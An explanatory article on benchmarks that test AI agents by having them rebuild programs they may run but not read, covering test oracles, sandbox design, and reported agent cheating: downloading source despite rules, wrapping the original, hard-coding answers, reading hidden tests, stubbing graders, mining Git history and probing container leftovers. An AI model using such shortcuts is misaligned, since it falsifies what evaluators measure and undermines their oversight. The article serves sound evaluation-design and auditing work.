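# Testing AI agents against a reference program they can run but not read

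## What is a reference oracle, and why test AI agents with one?

A reference oracle is a working program that serves as the standard for a second program. Users can run it on any input and see the output, but they cannot read its source code. In 2026 researchers began to build large tests of AI agents around such programs. An agent here is a language model that carries out a long task by typing commands into a computer. The agent receives the oracle and its manual and has to write a new program that behaves the same. A separate component then runs the new program on inputs the agent has not seen and compares the results with the oracle's.

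*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Meta, Stanford and Harvard, turns 200 open-source programs, from small utilities to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg, into tasks of this sort. The agent works without internet access and submits source code and a script that builds it. *MirrorCode*, developed by the research organization Epoch AI with the evaluation group METR, has 25 programs to rebuild, in areas such as bioinformatics, cryptography and data compression. The agent may run some of the tests while it works, and its program must match the original's output exactly on these and on others it never sees. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Padua and UC San Diego, presents SplitBench, a framework for grading existing coding tasks, most of which involve no program to copy. SplitBench is relevant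 here because a trusted component holds the expected answers outside every environment in which the agent's code runs.

The programs in ProgramBench and MirrorCode run from the command line, where the user types the program's name with some options and file names. The program writes its normal results as text to a channel called standard output and its error messages to another called standard error. When it stops, it returns an exit code, a small number that is zero by convention if the run succeeded. Programmers write source code, and for languages such as C, Rust and Go, a compiler translates it into a compiled binary, a file of machine instructions that a computer can execute but a person can hardly read.

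The agent's commands run in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, processes and network rules. The agent scaffold is the software that passes the language model's commands to the container and returns their output. Both benchmarks use simple scaffolds. Yang and colleagues chose mini-SWE-agent because it is minimal, and Epoch AI uses a basic agent from Inspect, a public evaluation library, with a few added tools.

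### The setting in symbols

Let P be the reference program, the original whose behavior the agent must reproduce. A query x is everything a user can feed the program in one run, including options, typed text and input files. P(x) is what an observer can see of the result. In ProgramBench that can be standard output, the exit code or files that the run creates; in MirrorCode it is standard output and standard error. The agent puts queries to P one after another, choosing each in the light of the earlier answers, and then submits a program of its own, the candidate Q. The grader is the trusted component that gives the verdict. It has a finite set T of inputs, the hidden tests, and the candidate passes if

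Q(x) = P(x) for every x in T.

The share of T on which the two agree can serve as a partial score. This assumes that P always returns the same output for the same input, so Yang and colleagues discard tests that the original does not pass every time.

Ideally, testing would establish whether Q and P agree on all inputs. The workshop paper *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) studies the search for an input on which two programs produce different outputs. This problem is undecidable in general: no procedure can take any two programs and always either find such an input or establish that none exists. Q and P are therefore compared only on the finite set T. A single mismatch proves that the candidate is wrong, but a candidate that matches on all of T may still differ from the reference on other inputs.

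A small example is a calendar utility whose manual says it takes a month and a year and prints the month as a grid, with weeks starting on Sunday. The agent runs it for February 2024 and gets back a heading, a line of weekday names and the dates 1 to 29, with the 1st under Thursday. The output shows the exact layout, including spacing that the manual may well have left out, and shows that 2024 was a leap year. Suppose the agent then writes a program that treats every fourth year as a leap year and counts weekdays forward and back from February 2024. This candidate is correct for every month from March 1900 to January 2100, including the one the agent saw.

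Now suppose that T contains February 1900. Years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) also uses this rule to explain software testing, because it is short and easy to get slightly wrong. The original prints 28 days beginning on a Thursday. The candidate fails because it prints 29 days beginning on a Wednesday; its extra leap day has also shifted the count of weekdays. If the hidden tests had covered only dates within living memory, nobody would have noticed the mistake. The agent could have found it with one more query to the original.

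On many Unix systems, the calendar program cal prints September 1752 with eleven dates missing, because Britain changed calendars that month. An agent that wrote a flawless modern calendar would fail on that input, since a correct program in this setting is one that behaves the same as the original, including its quirks and bugs.

### Two things called an oracle

In the theory of computation, an oracle is a black box that answers any question of a certain kind and reveals nothing else. The reference program is a query oracle in this sense, because the agent can run it but not read it. Yang and colleagues call the executable an "opaque oracle", and Epoch AI uses the term "black-box oracle".

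Software testers use the word "oracle" differently. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as any procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behavior from incorrect behavior. Formally, it is a partial function D from a record of inputs and responses to true or false (partial because it may give no verdict on some records). The component that Houlamy and colleagues call the Oracle is a test oracle in this sense, a grader that the agent cannot query.

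In the calendar example, the query oracle takes "February 1900" and returns a grid of dates. The grader takes a grid printed by another program, compares it with the expected grid, and returns a pass or a fail. An agent that could consult the grader at will might adjust its program until the verdict changed, without understanding why. ProgramBench and SplitBench give the agent no verdicts while it works, whereas Epoch AI supplies a tool that scores the agent's program on the visible tests only.

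Both oracles nevertheless draw on one source. The grader's expected answers are outputs of P, which means that the agent can work out the right answer to any hidden test that it happens to think of. Yang and colleagues rely on this when they defend their tests as fair: whatever a test expects, the agent could have discovered by running the same command. Only the choice of inputs has to stay secret. (The original must also be out of reach while the grader runs the candidate, or else a candidate could simply forward each input to it, but that is a matter of how one builds the grading.)

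### The test oracle problem

Barr and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to a 1978 work by William Howden. A test needs an input, a program, an output, and an oracle, which is a way to decide whether the output is right. Mughal and Bilal observe that the first three are usually easy to set up. The oracle is hard because for most programs nobody knows the right output in advance, and working it out by hand takes a lot of work. This is the test oracle problem. It is worst for programs that people write because they don't know the answer, such as a simulation of something nobody has measured.

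One remedy is to write the program twice. Davis and Weyuker, as Barr and colleagues recount, proposed a "pseudo-oracle", a second version that a different team writes independently, perhaps in a different programming language. The tester gives both versions the same input and accepts the result if the outputs agree. Agreement doesn't prove the result is correct, because two teams can make the same mistake, but comparing outputs takes much less work than checking them by hand.

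McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, made such comparisons routine at the computer makers DIGITAL and Compaq. His team generated random C programs, gave each one to several C compilers, and looked for cases where the results differed or a compiler crashed or never finished. Computers ran large numbers of these tests, and people examined only the disagreements. A disagreement could mean that one compiler was wrong, or that neither was, because the C standard leaves some choices to compiler writers.

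ProgramBench and MirrorCode use McKeeman's comparison, but nobody has to work out which program is at fault, because P is right by definition and every mismatch on a test counts against Q. Barr and colleagues call a test oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, and they say that test oracles cannot in general be both. Comparison with P is both for any single input, as long as "correct" means "what P does". The designers avoid the oracle problem only by choosing a task in which an existing program determines every answer, and no such program exists for most software that people want written.

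Independence also serves a different purpose in a benchmark. Mughal and Bilal argue that a verdict based on a second implementation is only as strong as that implementation's independence from the one under test. A benchmark designer who has declared the reference program P to be the truth doesn't need an independent check on P's answers, but does want the agent's program Q to be independent of P's source code. Otherwise, the score is weak evidence of whether the agent can build a program from observed behavior.

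### The human precedent

People were rebuilding programs without copying their code long before AI agents existed. In clean-room reimplementation, one group of engineers studies the original program and describes what it does, and a second group that has never seen the original's code writes a new program from the description. Companies used this method in the 1980s to make their own versions of the IBM PC's BIOS, the built-in software that starts the machine. Copyright protected IBM's code but did not stop others from writing different code for the same functions, and the separation between the two groups was evidence that the second had copied nothing. McKeeman mentions more everyday occasions for exact duplication, as when a firm retires old software and wants the replacement to behave identically, or when a newcomer challenges a dominant product.

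The benchmarks have no first group to write a description of the program, so the agent has to investigate it using the manual and the running program. The separation from the original code is also weaker than in a human clean room, because the originals are mostly open-source programs and, as Epoch AI acknowledges, the models have probably seen the code in training.

### What the design gains over skeletons and bug fixes

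Most earlier benchmarks for writing whole projects start from a skeleton. In Commit0, as Yang and colleagues describe it, the agent receives one of 54 Python libraries with the contents of every function and class removed. It fills in the missing code and is scored on the percentage of the library's own tests that pass. Many such tests are unit tests, which call one piece of the code by name. For example, a unit test for the calendar might call a function is_leap_year with the value 1900 and check that it returns false. A perfect calendar without a function of that name would fail the test. The benchmark therefore has to prescribe the names and the structure, which settles many of the design decisions for the agent.

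A test that only runs the finished program allows the candidate to use a different algorithm, code structure or language from the original. ProgramBench lets the agent choose the language, while Epoch AI assigns one, often different from the original's, so that the same program yields several tasks.

SWE-bench, the best-known bug-fixing benchmark, gives an agent the existing code from a public repository and a real bug report, and asks it to fix the bug. The report is a weak specification because it is only a few paragraphs by someone who wanted something fixed. Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings that some of SWE-bench's tests check for things that the task description doesn't make apparent, while others accept fixes that don't really solve the problem. A reference program addresses the first problem because the agent can run it to check any behavior that a test might require. Whether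 the tests accept incorrect solutions still depends on how well T covers what the program does.

A reference program also lets the examiner keep the answers away from the agent. Houlamy and colleagues give the example of a task in which the agent must extend a small scripting language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" yields "ace". The test file contains "ace", so an agent that manages to read the file can write the answer into its program and skip the feature. With a reference program, the examiner can record its outputs once, store them elsewhere, and compare them with what the agent's program prints, so no answer key has to be present where the agent works or where its code runs.

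This design suits programs that can be judged entirely by their output, but it does not measure how they produce it. Yang and colleagues concede that a candidate could be orders of magnitude slower than the original and still pass. They also present ProgramBench as a test of software design. The agent does have to decide on a structure for the whole program, but the tests do not grade that structure, so one long tangled file passes as easily as a tidy set of modules.

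P specifies the correct output for every input, but the agent can't read P, so it has to learn the outputs one input at a time and know which inputs to try. The manual helps by listing the options, and in MirrorCode the visible tests narrow the scope further. Epoch AI maintains that there is enough information for the tasks to be fair, and that is plainly true for any particular input, because the agent can run P on it. The agent with the faulty calendar could have checked February 1900 at any time, but nothing in its one query suggested that it should.

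## What do agents do when the original source is within reach?

An agent that has the reference program's source code doesn't need to guess which inputs to try, because the code contains every special case. If the program is open source, the agent can usually download that code. In early trial runs of ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues gave agents internet access and no explicit restrictions. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, sometimes identified where a program came from, typically from its help text, and downloaded the source from GitHub. It did this with tui-journal, a diary program for the terminal. The agent still had to write a script that built the program, but it skipped the work the benchmark is meant to measure. In a few other runs, an agent submitted a script that just called the original program.

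Nobody had told these agents not to use the original source, but Opus 4.5 still cheated by the definition that Hamin and Edelman gave in December 2025. They were writing for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. By their definition, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, so that the result is no longer a valid measurement. CAISI adds that what counts as cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model broke a stated rule or knew there was one.

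### Six kinds of cheating

Agents can cheat on a reference-program task in six main ways, which differ in what the agent must obtain. The example is the calendar program cal.

| Kind | What the agent does | Example with cal |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the source | Finds the original's code and copies or adapts it | Downloads the source code of cal |
| Wrapping the original | Submits a program that passes its input to the original | The candidate runs cal and prints what comes back |
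| Storing answers | Submits known outputs in place of a computation | The candidate holds a ready-made grid for each month in the tests |
| Reading the tests | Gets at the hidden inputs or expected outputs | Opens a file that lists February 1900 as a test |
| Tampering with the grader | Changes the component that gives the verdict, or what it reads | Replaces the comparison with a command that always reports a pass |
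| Recalling the code | Writes out code that the model saw in training | Reproduces the source of cal from memory |

One kind of reward hacking often leads to another. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026), an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor, describes an agent that obtained hidden test files and then wrote the expected error message into its code. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) gives a more elaborate example of stored answers, in which a function for rewriting search queries is a table with 16 entries, one for each test query. The function passes the tests but is useless for any other query.

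An agent can obtain the source without the internet. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists local routes as well as online ones, including searching a repository's stored history for a later fix. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models in training copied working code from a build folder that the environment's makers had forgotten to delete, and from a second copy of the source in a neighboring directory. Models can also tamper with the grader directly. Houlamy and colleagues cite a test by METR in which a model replaced the evaluator with a stub that accepted every submission. Recall differs from the other five because it needs nothing in the environment, so no barrier around the container can prevent it.

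### The open-internet experiment

To find out how often agents cheat when they can, Yang and colleagues reran ProgramBench with unrestricted internet access for four models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT 5 mini. This time the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before its task) included a rule against cheating. The prompt the benchmark's designers have published forbids cloning the original repository, fetching the source through a package manager (a tool for installing software), and searching the web for implementation details, "even if you recognize what the executable is". It also warns that an automated judge will disqualify cheats and that their transcripts will go on an "online wall of shame".

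Three instances each of GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged the run. Yang and colleagues used three model families to limit the effect of any one family's bias. Each judge independently read every command the agent had typed and looked for two violations, source lookup and wrapping. If at least five of the nine judges found a violation, the run counted as cheating.

The panel flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT 5 mini. For the first three models, source lookup made up 79 to 95% of the flagged cases. Some agents cloned the repository, while others installed the original through a package manager or read source code that a package manager had left on the disk.

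GPT 5 mini's 1% cheating rate may be a poor measure of its respect for rules, because the model may just have explored less. In the main experiment, without internet, it made about 15 calls per task, compared with 260 for Opus 4.6 and 475 for Sonnet 4.6. The experiment also doesn't show how much the prohibition helped, since Yang and colleagues report no cheating rate for the same models without it. But if the judges were right, two of the four models cheated on about a fifth of tasks despite a clear written rule, and another cheated on more than a third.

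### Why the judges could not settle it

The judges often contradicted one another. A standard measure of agreement within a panel is Fleiss' kappa, which asks how much of the agreement goes beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the share of pairs of judges that gave the same verdict on a run, averaged over all runs. C is the share expected to match if the judges voted at random in the same overall proportions, so C = q² + (1 − q)², where q is the share of all votes that were for "cheating". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

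Over all 786 runs that the panel judged, kappa was 0.57, which by convention counts as moderate agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of all votes were for cheating. Then the agreement expected by chance, C, is 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68, and a kappa of 0.57 corresponds to an observed agreement, A, of about 0.86. Two judges picked at random would agree on about 86% of runs, but chance alone would produce 68% agreement because most runs are clean and most votes are for no cheating.

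This arithmetic also explains why GPT 5 mini had the lowest kappa of the four models, 0.16, although the judges disagreed on only 16% of its tasks. Nearly every vote was "clean", so C was close to 1 and a few stray votes were enough to pull kappa down. For the other three models, the judges disagreed on 40 to 57% of tasks. Many of Sonnet 4.6's runs got no votes for cheating, and many got all nine. More of Opus 4.6's runs fell in between, which Yang and colleagues attribute to subtler methods.

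Much of the disagreement was about what counts as cheating. On the task handlr, a Rust program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened the folder where Cargo, Rust's package manager, keeps the source code of downloaded libraries, and read the code of several that handlr uses, including xdg-mime and clap. Five judges called this source lookup. Four called it legitimate, arguing that these were other people's libraries, already on the disk, and that the agent had never opened handlr's own code.

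The published rules support both sides. They forbid an agent to download the project itself as a dependency and then read its cached source, which this agent had not done, but they also name this folder as an example of where not to look. Apart from the rules, programmers routinely read the source of their libraries, and this isn't usually considered copying. But clap is the library that interprets a program's options and writes its help text and many of its error messages, so its code reveals a good deal about how the original behaves. The judges voted five to four to count the run as cheating.

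On another task, codesnap, the same model fetched pages from docs.rs, a site that hosts documentation for Rust libraries. The pages documented the codesnap project's own published library. Four judges considered this source lookup, but five considered it closer to consulting a reference manual, so the run passed. The panel therefore cleared an agent that had looked up the original project, even though it flagged another that had read only third-party code.

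Results elsewhere suggest that model judges are reliable when the violation is plain. In *EvilGenie* (2025), which uses short contest problems, GPT-5 as judge made one false accusation on the unambiguous problems and missed no known case. The paper cautions that larger codebases with more complex objectives are probably harder to judge. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reports a kappa of 0.87 between two judges overall but 0.52 on its most ambiguous kind of task, where the two applied different thresholds. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), four judges agreed more closely on how to rank runs by suspiciousness than on how to label them. If judges differ mainly in their thresholds, adding another judge won't help much, and someone has to decide beforehand whether a library's source is off limits.

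### Fixes from a repository's future

SWE-bench, the bug-fixing benchmark, had already shown that a test environment can expose the answers. Its repositories use Git, software that keeps every saved version of a project, and in many tasks the container included later versions with the bug already fixed. Yang and colleagues report that some models switched to a fixed version and submitted the difference between it and the faulty one as their own work. The benchmark's maintainers closed this loophole in October 2025. In each of the 20 most recent submissions, fewer than 1% of the 500 solutions had used it, so it changed each score by less than one percentage point.

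Later models made far more use of such openings. Jain had a model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. The copies of the tasks used in these runs still contained the later history. In 57% of the runs, the agent found the finished fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word, and in 9% it took the fix from the local Git history. When Cursor removed the history and restricted the network, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the score of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell by less than one point. Cursor sells coding tools and has an interest in how these models compare, but its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in this test, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

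An agent can suspect that an answer exists even if it doesn't recognize the program from its training. Jain describes a task based on an old bug in jq, a data-processing tool that is also one of ProgramBench's original programs. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq on its machine and couldn't, because that copy was newer than the fix. It inferred that someone had already solved the problem and began to search for the solution.

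The share of runs that contain copying overstates how much copying inflates the score. By Jain's count, 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix, yet blocking the main ways to retrieve it lowered the score by only 14 points. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. A leading model copied solutions verbatim from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and with GitHub blocked it still solved 237 of them. Apparently the model could do about two-thirds of these tasks without help and copied anyway, so copying does not prove a lack of ability. But the score can't be used as evidence of ability until someone repeats the test without the leak.

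Newer models do not always cheat more. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a confirmed violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the drop to better behavior, because they had not given every model the same access to Git history and the network. A model that stops cheating on a task may also fail it, which removes the task from the count of passes, but this explains only about seven percentage points of the drop for Fable 5.1. In a separate test with network access, Dan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 contacted code hosts in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded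 the task's own repository in 25 of those.

### What CAISI found in its logs

CAISI searched the transcripts of its own past evaluations, which it had collected for other purposes. CAISI says three reviewer models read each transcript along with a list of known tricks for that benchmark, the run's score and the intended solution. Each reviewer rated its confidence in its suspicions from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases that averaged at least 5. Staff then checked every successful cheat by hand. Unlike ProgramBench's vote, this method gives borderline cases an intermediate score, and CAISI used such cases to rewrite unclear rules.

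Hamin and Edelman sort the cases into two groups. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that reveals the answer, for example by obtaining the source or reading the tests. In grader gaming, it exploits the automatic scoring without doing what the task intends, for example by storing answers or disabling a check. They treat recall from training as a separate problem.

Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks, though CAISI regards its figures as lower bounds. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles where the agent must find a secret string, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 found published solutions online in 0.3% of runs. On SWE-bench Verified, the human-screened part of SWE-bench, o3 looked up a newer version of the code for two tasks, and o4-mini passed five by removing checks or adding special logic for the tests. Together, these cases made up about 0.3%. Claude Opus 4 looked at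 later versions in the Git history but never at the fix for the bug it was working on.

The highest rate was 4.8%, on CVE-Bench, where the agent must attack a server through one particular security flaw. Some models got the required effect by other means. GPT-4o, for example, kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. These agents needed no leaked answer because the grader checked only whether the server had gone down.

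Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI lists 14 models that tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded. Several models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified (o4-mini did so eight times), but the scoring system restores those files before grading. A low rate of successful cheating may therefore be due more to the benchmark's protections than to models rarely trying to cheat. That also makes CAISI's rates of under 1% hard to compare with Cursor's 57%, which came from a newer model on a different benchmark. The prompt matters too, since Jain saw more attempts when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping.

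### Prevention or detection

Yang and colleagues concluded from their experiment that ProgramBench should block the internet entirely. They had first tried listing forbidden actions in the instructions and having judges catch violations, but this became what they call a "cat-and-mouse game". When the rules forbade downloading code from GitHub, the more capable models got the same code through a package manager. The forbidden actions were also hard to define. While working on FFmpeg, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure whether it was allowed to download a library in the same repository as FFmpeg's source.

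Blocking internet access has drawbacks. In CAISI's logs, agents mostly used the internet to install software packages, and some consulted documentation, as any programmer would. The median original program in ProgramBench depends on ten other packages at run time, but the agent can use only what is already in its container and must write the rest itself. Yang and colleagues also had to leave out programs that only work online, such as a chess client that finds opponents on a website. The score therefore measures how an agent performs under conditions that few programmers ever face. With access blocked, the benchmark also no longer shows whether a model would follow the rules if it could break them, which matters to anyone who lets an agent work unsupervised.

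Some evaluators give agents partial internet access. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline but lets agents in its cybersecurity tests install packages and visit selected sites. Cursor's stricter setup allows access only to approved package registries, the public collections from which package managers download. That restriction may be enough for a bug-fixing benchmark, but it would not work for ProgramBench. Those registries include many of the original programs with their source, and agents in the open-internet experiment obtained source code this way. An evaluator could offer a private registry with the originals removed, but would then have to find every fork and renamed copy.

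An agent without network access may still reach protected material through files in its container. In Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the containers have no network access, and Epoch AI also deletes all Git history from after the bug report. Luo and colleagues show that such a cleanup can easily miss something. On one SWE-Bench Pro task, they removed the Git history through which an agent had reached protected material. The agent's original command failed when they repeated it, so the repair looked complete. But a readable copy of a withheld test remained elsewhere in the container, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts.

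Evaluators who rely on prevention therefore still need to read transcripts to check whether an agent reached something it should not have been able to reach, but they no longer have to decide whether reading clap's source was fair. Even a network barrier works only if it is built well. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while searching for material related to their tasks. A reference-program benchmark also has to keep one copy of the original program in the container, because the agent needs to run it.

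## How can an agent run a program that it cannot read?

The agent's container holds the original program as a compiled binary, whose machine instructions are hard to read but not secret. A disassembler lists them one per line, and a decompiler reconstructs something resembling source code. Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency, does both. Even `strings`, a utility that lists the text inside a file, would show an agent most of a program's error messages, including those for errors it never thought to trigger. The designers therefore have to stop the agent from reading the file and remove anything else in the container that reveals how the program works.

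### From repository to container

Yang and colleagues leave most of the construction to an agent, mini-SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5. They allow it three dollars for each of three jobs: compiling the program, writing the tests, and removing implementation details from the documentation. To compile the program, the agent works in a container that holds the project's whole repository. It reads the build instructions, installs whatever is missing, and records the successful commands in a script. At the end, the container still holds material that the agent under test must not see.

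In an early design, the agent under test worked in this same container after a cleanup. A model wrote a second script, clean.sh, to delete the source code and anything else that revealed the implementation. These scripts were good at deleting source code but often missed hidden files and the by-products of compilation. On Rust projects, these included Cargo's cache of library source code and the `target` folder, which holds a build's intermediate results. Yang and colleagues added explicit reminders to remove such caches and folders. But C and C++ build tools vary so much that leftovers could be almost anywhere, and agents still found them during the test.

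In the final design, Yang and colleagues copy only the executable from the build into a fresh image (the template from which Docker, the container software, creates a container). Unlike cleaning, this doesn't require them to think of everything that might leak. The image contains Ubuntu Linux, Python, Git, compilers for Rust, Go, C and C++, and tmux, which lets an agent operate full-screen terminal programs. The same software is installed for all 200 tasks. The published prompt still forbids agents to relink compiled fragments that they find in the workspace. This rule may be left over from the earlier design, since the new one should leave no such fragments.

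The documentation has to come from the repository, so it still needs some cleaning. An agent removes the source code and any implementation details and keeps what a user of the program would need. Otherwise, the agent under test could learn from developer notes which algorithms the program uses and how its code is organized. As in the abandoned design, a model has to recognize everything that should be removed. The risk is smaller here because the models were good at deleting source code, and the caches and compiled fragments stay in the other container.

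Next, Yang and colleagues delete the project's version history, which contains past versions of the source code, the project's online address, the names of its branches and the developers' messages to one another. They replace it with a single anonymous commit (a saved version in Git). This only partly hides the project's name, because many programs print their own name in their help text. Removing it there would change the behavior that the agent has to reproduce.

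Some hidden tests give the program an image, a sound recording or a spreadsheet, and an agent without internet access may be unable to produce such a file. A script therefore copies the tests' input files into the container unless they are in a common text format. The agent gets PNG images, MP3 recordings and files in formats peculiar to one program, but not PHP scripts for the PHP interpreter or C files for the compiler tinycc, which it can write itself. This leaks a little information about the hidden tests, because the agent sees some of their inputs, though not the commands that go with them. Yang and colleagues accept the leak because they don't want a model to fail for lack of a sample file. They expect agents to need these files less in future, since agents on several image-processing tasks wrote short Python scripts to draw their own test pictures.

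Last, the container runs without internet access, which prevents the downloads that agents made in the open-internet experiment. It keeps the loopback interface (127.0.0.1), through which programs on the same machine communicate. Eighteen of the 200 originals are networking tools, such as web clients and port scanners, and an agent can run them against a small server that it starts inside the container.

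People who run the benchmark with other software may have to relax the network rule. A third-party port of ProgramBench for Harbor, a framework for running agent evaluations, also supports agents such as Claude Code, which run inside the container and have to reach their language model from there. The port therefore allows connections only to the model providers' servers. Some providers offer web search through those same servers, so users of such a port have to make sure web search is off.

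### What mode 111 does

Yang and colleagues set the executable's permissions to 111. Every file on a Unix system has an owner and a group, and it carries three sets of permission bits: one for the owner, one for members of the group and one for everybody else. Each set has a bit for reading (r), one for writing (w) and one for executing (x). People usually write a set as a single digit:

digit = 4r + 2w + x

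Each letter is 1 if the permission exists and 0 if it doesn't. Most installed programs have mode 755, which means the owner may read, write and execute the file (4 + 2 + 1 = 7), and everybody else may only read and execute it (4 + 1 = 5). In mode 111, all three sets contain only the execute bit.

An agent can run a file it cannot read because the kernel, the core of the operating system, loads the instructions for it. When the agent types the program's name, the kernel checks the execute bit, brings the instructions into memory and starts the program. When the agent tries to open the same file in Ghidra or copy it, the kernel checks the read bit instead. That bit is not set, so the kernel denies access.

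This only works for an ordinary user. The kernel lets root, the administrator account, read a file regardless of its read bit, and a file's owner can change the bits. The agent's commands must therefore run under an account that doesn't own the file and can't become root. This requirement is easy to overlook because Docker runs commands as root unless the image or the evaluator specifies another account. It barely limits agents in ProgramBench, since they would mostly use root access to install system packages, and they can install hardly any without internet access.

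The original also has to be a compiled program. The kernel can't run a Python script directly, so it starts the Python interpreter, which runs with the agent's permissions and has to read the script. A script with mode 111 won't run because the interpreter can't read it, and making the script readable lets the agent read it too. Yang and colleagues look for projects in compiled languages such as C, C++, Go and Rust, which mostly avoids the problem. (The PHP and Lua tasks avoid it too, because the original is the interpreter, which is compiled.) However, one of the 200 projects is written in Java, and Java programs normally consist of files that a separate program, the Java virtual machine, has to read. An evaluator would have to turn such a project into a self-contained native executable or protect it in some other way. Shared libraries, the files of compiled code that a program loads when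 it starts, raise the same problem. The program needs permission to read them, so the project's own code has to be inside the executable.

Finally, an agent could try to inspect the program while it runs. The program's instructions are in memory, where a debugger could read them, and tracing tools such as strace and ltrace record the calls it makes to the kernel or to its libraries. Linux restricts this with a rule separate from the file's permission bits. If a user starts a program that the user can't read, the kernel won't let that user attach a debugger to the process, and by default it saves no copy of the memory if the program crashes. A container with special debugging privileges can override this protection, so an evaluator has to withhold those privileges. The evaluator also has to check that the rule holds on the machines that will host the test, since containers use their host's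 kernel.

### Is decompilation impossible?

Yang and colleagues claim that their measures together "ensure that decompilation is impossible". When they introduce the measures, they say more cautiously that the aim is to make decompilation and similar shortcuts impossible "or more difficult". The stronger claim is right if the agent has an ordinary account, the whole program is in one native executable, the kernel blocks debuggers, and the container holds no readable copy of the program.

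Their own account raises a doubt about this last point. They say that the single commit in the new version history contains the documentation and the executable. Git keeps its own copy of every committed file, and the permissions on the visible file don't carry over to that copy. If their description is literally accurate, the program's bytes are also stored in a second place that mode 111 doesn't protect. The design requires that no readable copy exist anywhere in the container, including in the version history, backups and temporary folders. Luo and colleagues found the same kind of oversight on SWE-Bench Pro, where a withheld test survived in a second location after a cleanup.

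*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), which uses ProgramBench to test a reasoning method for agents, deliberately supplies another copy. The workspace contains the original as ./executable and a backup as ./executable_orig, presumably because the agent's own build would otherwise overwrite the only copy. The prompt prohibits binary analysis of ./executable and says the restriction applies only to that file. An evaluator who provides a backup has to give it the same permissions as the original, and should word the rule to cover the program under any name.

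ProgramBench's prompt also prohibits decompilers, disassemblers, strace, ltrace and similar tools. Yang and colleagues explain that even if decompilation is impossible, an agent without such rules may waste turns attempting it. The rules also cover methods that the permission bits don't block. They require the agent to get all its information about the original through the normal user interface, by giving it options and input and observing the results. An agent that traced the program's calls could learn things no user sees, such as which files the program looks for at startup, without reading any of its instructions. If a barrier is faulty, the written rule settles whether using the gap was a violation.

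The protection has to be on the file itself because the designers couldn't solve the problem by removing the analysis tools. Agents may analyze any binary they have built themselves, as programmers do when debugging, and the standard Linux compiler packages include a disassembler. Later users of the benchmark have also kept the written ban. *HarnessPro* (2026), which develops instructions and control software for agents, has an instruction file for ProgramBench that forbids decompilation, tracing and any reuse of the reference executable.

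MirrorCode exposes its oracle in much the same way. As Epoch AI describes it, the agent has execute-only access to the original, so it can run the program with any arguments and see its outputs. The agent works in a Docker container without internet access, and scoring takes place in a separate sandbox that doesn't contain the original. Epoch AI also tested its environments by explicitly telling an agent to get a high score by bypassing the normal evaluation. No agent succeeded with the current scaffold. This doesn't prove that cheating is impossible, since a stronger model might succeed, but it is a better check than a list of precautions because the agent may find a gap that the list missed.

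### Keeping the program on another machine

An evaluator could also keep the original out of the agent's container. The agent would get a small stand-in program that sends each input to a second machine, where the original runs, and returns the output. The agent could then have root access and any tools, and the original could even be a Python script, because the container would hold no file of the original for the agent to read. The evaluator could also record every query or limit the number of queries. Such a limit is difficult to enforce when the original runs in the agent's container.

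The most obvious drawback of running the original on another machine is the delay. Suppose one run of a small program takes 5 milliseconds and the round trip to the other machine adds 100. An agent that compares its own program with the original on 10,000 inputs, one after another, would wait 50 seconds for a local original and 17.5 minutes for a remote one. ProgramBench gives each agent six hours, so this is tolerable, and the relay could reduce the delay by accepting inputs in batches. But an agent that tests its work after every change would face the delay many times.

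Files are harder to relay. Ripgrep, one of ProgramBench's originals, searches whole directories, and other programs create or modify files. A relay has to copy everything the program might read to the other machine, run the program there, and bring back every change. If the relay loses a detail, such as a file's date or permissions, the agent sees a result that the original would not have produced locally. The agent will then imitate the relay's mistake and fail hidden tests because of it.

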